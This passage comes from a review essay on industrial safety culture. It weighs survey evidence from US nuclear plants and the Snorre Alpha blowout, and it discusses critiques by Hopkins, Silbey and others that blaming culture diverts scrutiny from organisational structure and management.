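Nearly all of this evidence concerns injuries to individual workers, because disasters are too rare to correlate with survey scores. A firm that prevents cuts and falls would do well in a study of injury rates, even if one of its pipes was about to rupture.

### A survey of American nuclear plants

Morrow and colleagues came closer to the original question. In the summer of 2010 they surveyed 63 nuclear sites, 97% of those operating in the United States, and obtained 2,876 usable responses. They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of plant performance in 2010 and again in 2011, including unplanned emergency shutdowns, inspectors' findings, and complaints that staff took to the regulator. None of these is a disaster, but unlike minor worker injuries, they bear on whether the reactor is under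 control.

Plants with better survey scores tended to perform better. The overall score had a statistically significant correlation with six of the 11 performance measures in 2010 and with seven in 2011. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 22 comparisons, so the survey measured something related to performance. The significant correlations ranged from about 0.26 to 0.45, which means that most of the variation between plants had other sources.

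The detailed results were less stable than the overall ones. Only three measures correlated significantly with the overall score in both years. Workers' opinion of their training had a correlation of −0.46 with emergency shutdowns in 2010, but only −0.09 a year later. The negative sign means that plants where workers rated their training highly tended to have fewer shutdowns.

The overall score did not correlate significantly with the industrial accident rate in either year, though it came close in 2011, when two of the nine factors did correlate significantly. This is not very surprising, because many of the questions were about nuclear safety, and there is little reason to expect a cautious attitude to the reactor to prevent falls from ladders. The result suggests that injury rates are a poor test of whether a survey can detect the conditions for a major accident.

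Personal responsibility for safety, the factor that came closest to measuring workers' own attitudes, was the least informative and was unrelated to most of the measures. It consisted of statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", and nearly everyone agreed strongly, giving an average of 6.54 out of 7. Questions about management's commitment, or about whether staff promptly report problems, distinguished better between plants.

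Judging by the figures that Morrow and colleagues report, differences between sites account for only about 6% of the variation in individual answers, so people at the same site disagreed far more than sites differed on average. With about 46 respondents per site, the sites' overall averages were still reliable enough to compare, but their averages on five of the nine factors fell short of the usual standard for reliability.

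Two of the three authors worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the third for the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which owns the survey data. They nonetheless cautioned that a single survey could not establish cause and effect, and that no threshold separates a healthy safety culture from an unhealthy one.

### Snorre Alpha

The best-known case against surveys comes from Snorre Alpha, an oil and gas platform off Norway. Its workforce completed a safety culture survey in 2003. In 2004 the operator, Statoil, lost control of a well, and gas engulfed the platform. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) recount that most of the crew left by helicopter while about 35 people stayed. The gas did not ignite, and after several attempts the remaining crew stopped the flow by pumping heavy drilling mud into the well.

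Antonsen (2009), in *Assessing safety culture*, compared a survey of a platform's workers with two investigations of an incident there. The survey had given a favourable picture of the platform's safety culture, but the investigators found serious weaknesses in it. The comparison is valuable because the survey was done before the incident, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit.

This one case refutes the claim that a good score rules out a serious incident, but it cannot show how often surveys miss such dangers. For that, a researcher would also need platforms that scored well and had no incident, and platforms that scored badly. The culture may also have changed in the months between the survey and the blowout. Finally, the investigators knew the outcome, and practices that look reckless in a report on a blowout might have seemed ordinary to them a month before it.

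The rescue raises a further problem for questionnaires, many of which treat following the rules as a sign of a good climate. According to Wackers and Coeckelbergh, the crew violated several safety regulations when they restored the main power and fought to regain control of the well. Following the rules probably is a good sign on most days, but answers to a question about rule-following don't distinguish a careless crew from one that knows when a rule no longer serves its purpose.

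### The case for a narrower measure

Defenders of surveys can accept much of this if they claim less for surveys. Zohar later narrowed his definition of climate to employees' perceptions of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. A questionnaire he developed with Gil Luria covers what managers require and whether supervisors enforce it. On this definition, it is not a problem that the largest factor concerns management, because the survey is supposed to measure workers' view of management's priorities. Guldenmund has moved some way towards this position. He regards Zohar's approach as similar to his own, and accepts that workers judge how much the organisation cares about them from the effort they see managers make.

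The National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* goes further and recommends regular assessments of safety culture because they "hold promise as leading indicators", or signs of trouble that appear before accidents. "Promise" is a fair word, since the prospective studies and the nuclear survey justify investigating a low score, though none of the evidence makes a high score a reason to relax.

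Cooper defends the concept of safety culture but criticises attitude surveys. In his 2016 review, he found that attitude and climate surveys had weak or non-existent relationships with incidents, injuries and observed behaviour, and he called relying on them alone "fatally flawed". This sounds harsher than the meta-analyses partly because Morrow and colleagues describe correlations of this size as medium. Cooper advises companies to put at least 80% of their effort into management systems and managers' behaviour. He is a consultant who pioneered behavioural safety programmes in Britain, and a safety management company published the review, so the advice favours the kind of work he is known for. However, the advice is consistent with the nuclear result that questions about personal responsibility revealed very little.

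A survey's value also depends on the decisions that follow from it, and Guldenmund observes that few studies report any. One exception is Norway's rail administration, which put considerable effort into correcting the problems that the 2010 assessment had found. After examining the 2011 follow-up study, Rolfsen concluded that the corrective measures suffered from much the same organisational shortcomings they were meant to fix. He advised the administration to understand the values and assumptions behind its everyday practice before trying anything more specific.

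## Accident inquiries and field studies: worker attitudes or organisational structure?

A manager who blames a poor survey score on the workforce will try to change what workers think. Hopkins and other critics argue that talk of safety culture leads accident investigators and companies to the same remedy, and so spares the people who decide budgets, staffing and schedules from scrutiny. Their evidence comes mostly from inquiries and fieldwork, in which a researcher can trace a worker's action back to decisions made much higher in the organisation.

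### From culture to blame

Hopkins criticises the assumption, common among managers, that a culture consists of individual attitudes. He quotes the safety adviser of a large company, who wanted workers to count safety among their "primary core personal values" and to regard even a first-aid injury as unacceptable. The company reasoned that workers with this mindset would also have it at home, so it promoted safety there too. Hopkins thinks this was very unlikely to succeed, because a worker's attitude to risk depends on the group he is with. A worker who is careful on site may spend the weekend with a hang-gliding club whose members admire people who fly close to the limit, and his employer has no influence over the club.

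The next step is to name the culture as the root cause of an accident. Hopkins discusses the phrase "culture of casual compliance", meaning that staff followed rules when it suited them. People have used it of the staff at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. He finds the phrase useful as a description because it groups together lapses that might otherwise seem unconnected. An investigator can then ask whether poor procedures, weak supervision or the wrong incentives produced them. If the investigator instead offers the culture as the explanation, the inquiry ends there and the staff are blamed. The company retrains or disciplines them and leaves the procedures and incentives alone.

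BP had already tried to change how people at Texas City thought. A few months before the explosion, it ran workshops that taught staff to notice faint signs of danger. Hopkins said in a 2018 talk that the staff became good at this and reported what they noticed, but that BP had set aside no resources to act on the reports and the staff soon lost faith in the exercise.

Investigators can use the term without blaming workers. The Baker Panel, an independent inquiry into BP's American refineries, published a report of roughly 150 pages in 2007. In *Taming Prometheus*, Silbey (2009) counted more than 390 uses of "safety culture" in it. Yet the panel held the corporate board responsible and criticised underfunded management and overloaded staff. BP had judged its safety by individual injuries and, because these were falling, had wrongly concluded that its plants were under control. BP had also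 listed workers' fatigue as a root cause of the explosion. The panel traced that fatigue to a policy of routine overtime instead of hiring more people.

Another of Silbey's examples is less convincing. She writes that the judge who led the inquiry into the 1988 rail accident at Clapham Junction in London, which killed 35 people, aimed his advice on safety culture at the labourers and not at management. But he called for better recruitment and training and an end to excessive overtime, all of which managers control.

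### Norway's culture rule

In 2001 Norway's petroleum regulator began to require companies to promote a sound "health, environment and safety culture". *‘Culture’ as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik, 2015) analyses the regulator's documents, including five accident reports, and interviews with six of its staff. One report concerned a worker crushed to death between two containers in 2002. The investigators took widespread violations of procedure as a sign of a poor culture, and listed that culture among the causes of the violations. Bye and colleagues object that this reasoning is circular and can end the search for causes too early.

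Oil companies responded to the rule with programmes to make individual workers comply with procedures. This surprised the regulator's staff. One of them told the researchers that the staff had been concerned about management and the work environment. Another said that trade unions had taken an earlier report that mentioned culture as an insult to their members.

The case supports the last step of the blame argument better than the step before it. Besides culture, the investigators of the 2002 death identified inadequate training and supervision, and serious failures in the oil company's management, which had known about the violations and done nothing. The companies nevertheless concentrated on the workers. The wording of the rule may have encouraged them, since it described a sound culture as one that helps everyone to take responsibility for safety. In 2011 the regulator rewrote the rule,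 and its guidelines now stated that culture "is not an individual quality". Investigators of a leak in 2012 considered using the term but instead wrote about inadequate design, poor work instructions and weak risk assessment.

Bye and colleagues recommend that investigators consider leaving the term out, and that separate bodies handle punishment and learning. Their evidence is limited because they held the interviews in 2013, long after the events, and chose documents that the officials remembered, so they can only suggest that the accident reports encouraged the compliance programmes. *Regulating the intangible*, a later Norwegian study, is more favourable to regulating culture, which it credits with helping the regulator and the industry address informal and systemic aspects of safety.

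INSAG-4 gives managers much of the responsibility, so the blame argument applies more to what some companies later did in the name of safety culture than to the report. A company that responds to INSAG-4 with a mindset campaign has ignored most of it. Still, Norway's experience suggests that a regulator cannot rely on good intentions if companies can so easily interpret "culture" as "attitudes".

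### Hopkins's alternative

Hopkins defines culture as the collective practices of a group, and he judges whether a practice belongs to a culture by what happens to people who depart from it. When he walked down a staircase at one company's headquarters with a bag in each hand, a manager offered to take one so that he could hold the handrail. By this test, holding the handrail is part of the company's culture. Signs at his own university tell cyclists to dismount, but nobody does and nothing happens to them, so dismounting is not part of the university's culture.

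He prefers this definition partly because managers can change practices more easily than values. He expects values to follow, as they did with seat belts. Few drivers wore them until the law made them compulsory, and most people now think they are a good idea. On his account, practices depend on organisational structure, which covers reporting lines, incentives, staffing, monitoring and the distribution of authority. He illustrates this with a railway, an oil company and a shipyard.

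The railway case is an accident at Glenbrook, near Sydney, that killed several people in 1999. The inquiry found that a culture of on-time running was one of the causes, because it encouraged drivers to speed. Hopkins describes what sustained this culture. Senior managers received punctuality figures twice a day, after each peak hour, and there were many employees whose only job was to keep trains on time. One driver told the inquiry how his supervisor questioned him when he was late: "You lost time, son? Where?" In extreme cases a late driver could be fined or suspended for a day. The case shows that an effective structure can make a railway more dangerous, and it is the best documented of the three because the evidence connects the priorities of senior managers to the pressure on individual drivers.

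BP changed its structure after a blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 nearly destroyed the company. Before then, its safety experts had little power and no strong reporting line to the centre, according to *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018), a discussion of Hopkins's work. Afterwards, each regional business had a safety manager who sat on its management committee but answered to a more senior safety manager, and through that person's superiors to the chief executive. These managers could oppose the head of their own business without endangering their careers. Hopkins writes that the resulting culture gave more weight to operational excellence. His evidence is a remark by one of these safety managers, who told him unprompted that "structure builds culture". The manager had a stake in the new arrangement, and Hopkins gives no accident figures from before and after the change. The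 Baker Panel had also told BP to strengthen corporate oversight three years before the blowout, which suggests that a structural diagnosis is not enough by itself.

In the third case, Shell ordered vessels from a shipyard in South Korea, where shipyard deaths were common. Shell demanded that the yard dismiss the manager in charge whenever a worker died, where some managers might have put the deaths down to Korean culture. Hopkins says that the first dismissal changed behaviour at once, though he gives no numbers here either, and he uses the story against consultants who claim that culture change takes five to seven years. The remedy is also hard to reconcile with his warning that blame stops people from asking why an accident happened, because the yard dismissed managers without first establishing whether they were at fault. He could reply that the dismissals gave the remaining managers a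 reason to look for causes themselves.

Hopkins also cites research by Mearns and Yule, who found that national values affected workers' behaviour and accident rates less than workers' perceptions of their managers' commitment to safety did. This is stronger support than the shipyard story, but perceived commitment is what safety climate surveys measure. The finding shows that management matters more than nationality, but not how much of the effect comes from structure.

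In his book *Organising for Safety* (2019), Hopkins uses material from petroleum companies, mines and the Australian Air Force to argue that educational campaigns seldom change a culture, that decentralised companies allow production to take precedence over safety, and that central control of risk favours operational excellence. According to SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure* (2019), he compares companies' organisational charts at the time of a disaster with those they adopted afterwards. The later charts show what boards believed had gone wrong. To show that decentralisation was the cause, he would also need to know how many decentralised companies have had no disaster.

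In 2014 the Safety Institute of Australia similarly advised companies, in a passage that Hopkins quotes, to stop trying to change "safety culture" and instead change the management practices that directly affect the control of risk. The institute also saw little evidence that safety culture is related to safety performance. That claim is harder to accept after the survey of American nuclear plants, but the advice is still sound, because a manager can fix a permit system without deciding whether to call it culture.

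### Power, conflict and inequality

Silbey's criticism also covers why the term became popular. She searched three databases and found more than 2,250 articles that mentioned safety culture between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the previous decade and none before 1980. The yearly rate had risen almost fivefold. She connects this rise with the weakening since the 1980s of regulators, trade unions, liability law and insurers, which had shared out the costs of accidents and given companies reasons to prevent them. In her view, talk of safety culture returns responsibility to individuals.

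Silbey claims only an affinity between the two trends, not causation. Her counts are consistent with this claim but do not test it. The term could have spread simply because people needed to explain Chernobyl and later disasters, and she gives no figures for comparable terms that might distinguish between the two explanations.

She sorts the literature into three conceptions of culture:

- **Culture as causal attitude.** Researchers measure individual attitudes and treat them as causes of safe or unsafe conduct.
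- **Culture as engineered organisation.** Researchers look for designs that make organisations reliable, such as backup systems, constant training and local authority to act quickly.
- **Culture as emergent and indeterminate.** Researchers take the interpretive view, and doubt that anyone can engineer a culture to prevent accidents.

Silbey favours the third. She argues that writers who promote safety culture hardly mention power, conflict or inequality. They acknowledge that senior managers have more authority and advise managers to use it, but overlook its effect on subordinates. Workers at the bottom often have the most important information but are the least likely to be believed. Everyone benefits from safety, but not equally, and a manager who assumes that all employees share his interests will not ask why some keep quiet. Her criticism does not apply to every writer on the subject,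 since Pidgeon had listed politics and power among the neglected questions in 1998.

Some of the fieldwork she reviews shows what a researcher can learn by looking for conflict. Scott Sagan studied American nuclear weapons, which had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion. He found that there had been many near misses and that the military had learned little from them, because rival groups kept information from one another. In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in all four went off. The bomber was in the air as part of a backup system, so a measure meant to increase security had created a hazard. A survey of the crews' attitudes would probably not have revealed any of this.

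Stian Antonsen also wrote in 2009 that safety researchers seldom address power. *Revisiting the issue of power in safety research* returns to his article and considers what happens when groups with different expertise, language and methods have to deal with an ill-defined problem together. Suppose a platform's drillers distrust a pressure reading that the engineers on shore consider normal. If the engineers have the authority to decide, their interpretation becomes official, whether or not it is correct. Researchers who assume a single shared culture would miss this dispute.

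Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2014), in *Setting culture apart*, propose studying such cases by reserving "culture" for systems of meaning, beliefs, norms and values. They separate it from behaviour and social structure so that researchers can examine how each affects the others. They describe hospitals that train junior members of surgical teams to question the surgeon. The training may change what people believe they ought to do, but trainee surgeons still need letters of recommendation from the senior surgeons they are supposed to challenge. A hospital that describes all of this as its culture may not notice that the training has not changed this dependence.

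### Does structure explain more than culture?

Myers and colleagues reject Hopkins's preferred definition of culture, "the way we do things around here", because it takes in hierarchy, job design and even technology, and so excludes hardly anything. The breadth of the definition weakens his railway case. Hopkins describes the culture of on-time running as a set of practices, including the twice-daily reports and the penalties for lateness, but he also names these reports and penalties as the structure that created the culture, which would make them a cause of themselves. The terms that Myers and colleagues propose make the case clearer. The monitoring was structure, the speeding was behaviour, and the culture was whatever drivers believed about how lateness compared with speeding. A researcher could then ask whether drivers sped because they shared the belief or only because they feared the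 fine.

Structural explanations can also end too early, without explaining what produced the structure. Edgar Schein holds that leaders create cultures through what they systematically notice, measure and reward. Hopkins argues that this fits his own view that structure creates culture, because leaders who care about a result build the structure that produces it. He thinks leaders care because they respond to regulators, public opinion and the threat of prosecution, and he doubts that today's chief executives are morally better than those of two generations ago. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Boeing's failures illustrate fundamental flaws in modern business values* (2025) reports that his more recent book on Boeing's 737 MAX traces the crisis to economic and political forces and to hazardous managerial ideologies. But an ideology is a set of shared beliefs, which many writers would call a culture. Hopkins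 now explains structure partly through the beliefs of executives, although he began by treating structure as the cause of culture.

A structural explanation can still be useful if it is specific. A manager who learns that fitters lose their bonus if they stop to fit the guard knows exactly what to change, whereas "poor organisational structure" would be as uninformative as "poor safety culture". It may even be unclear which way to change the structure. Hopkins draws on research into high-reliability organisations when he recommends central control of risk, but Silbey reports that the same research favours decentralised decisions in an emergency. A company can follow both recommendations if its crews may act on a danger at once while its safety specialists report to head office, but it could not work this out from the word "structure" alone.

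Structural explanations also face the problem of hindsight. Silbey faults BP for blaming fatigue at Texas City when workers at sites without a major accident were tired too. The same objection applies to blaming the overtime policy that made them tired, if the other sites also relied on overtime. A common condition may still be a cause, just as drunk driving causes crashes even though many drunk drivers get home safely, but an inquiry into a single explosion cannot show how much the condition raised the risk. Comparing organisations can help. In work that Silbey reviews, Diane Vaughan compared NASA, which lost two space shuttles, with the American air traffic control system, where staff openly discuss even minor mishaps. The two organisations differ in many other ways, but the comparison includes one that was not selected for having failed.

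Some accidents need to be explained by both organisational structure and workers' beliefs. Silbey describes an oil field in California where pipes leaked for 38 years. The agencies responsible were organised to deal with sudden spills. Workers in the field had also come to regard the leaks as normal, so new reporting lines alone would not have helped.

### Comparing the remedies

The blame argument implies that measures aimed at individuals should prevent fewer accidents than measures aimed at the organisation. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), including Guldenmund, compared the two in a systematic review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*. They grouped measures into attempts to change attitudes, behaviour or physical fitness, attempts to change a group's climate and norms, and structural measures such as engineering and the enforcement of laws. In a summary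 on the website Sociology Lens, they report that workplaces too often rely on measures directed at individuals, which protect workers less than those at group or organisational level.

This is better evidence than any single inquiry, because the reviewers did not start from a disaster. It supports Hopkins's case against campaigns for hearts and minds. It helps less in deciding between structure and culture, because the reviewers classed coaching, feedback and changes in safety leadership as ways to modify climate, norms and culture. A company can apply these to whole groups. The Campbell Collaboration, the research network that published the review, notes that the search for studies ended in July 2015. The review also concerns workplace accidents in general rather than disasters like Texas City.
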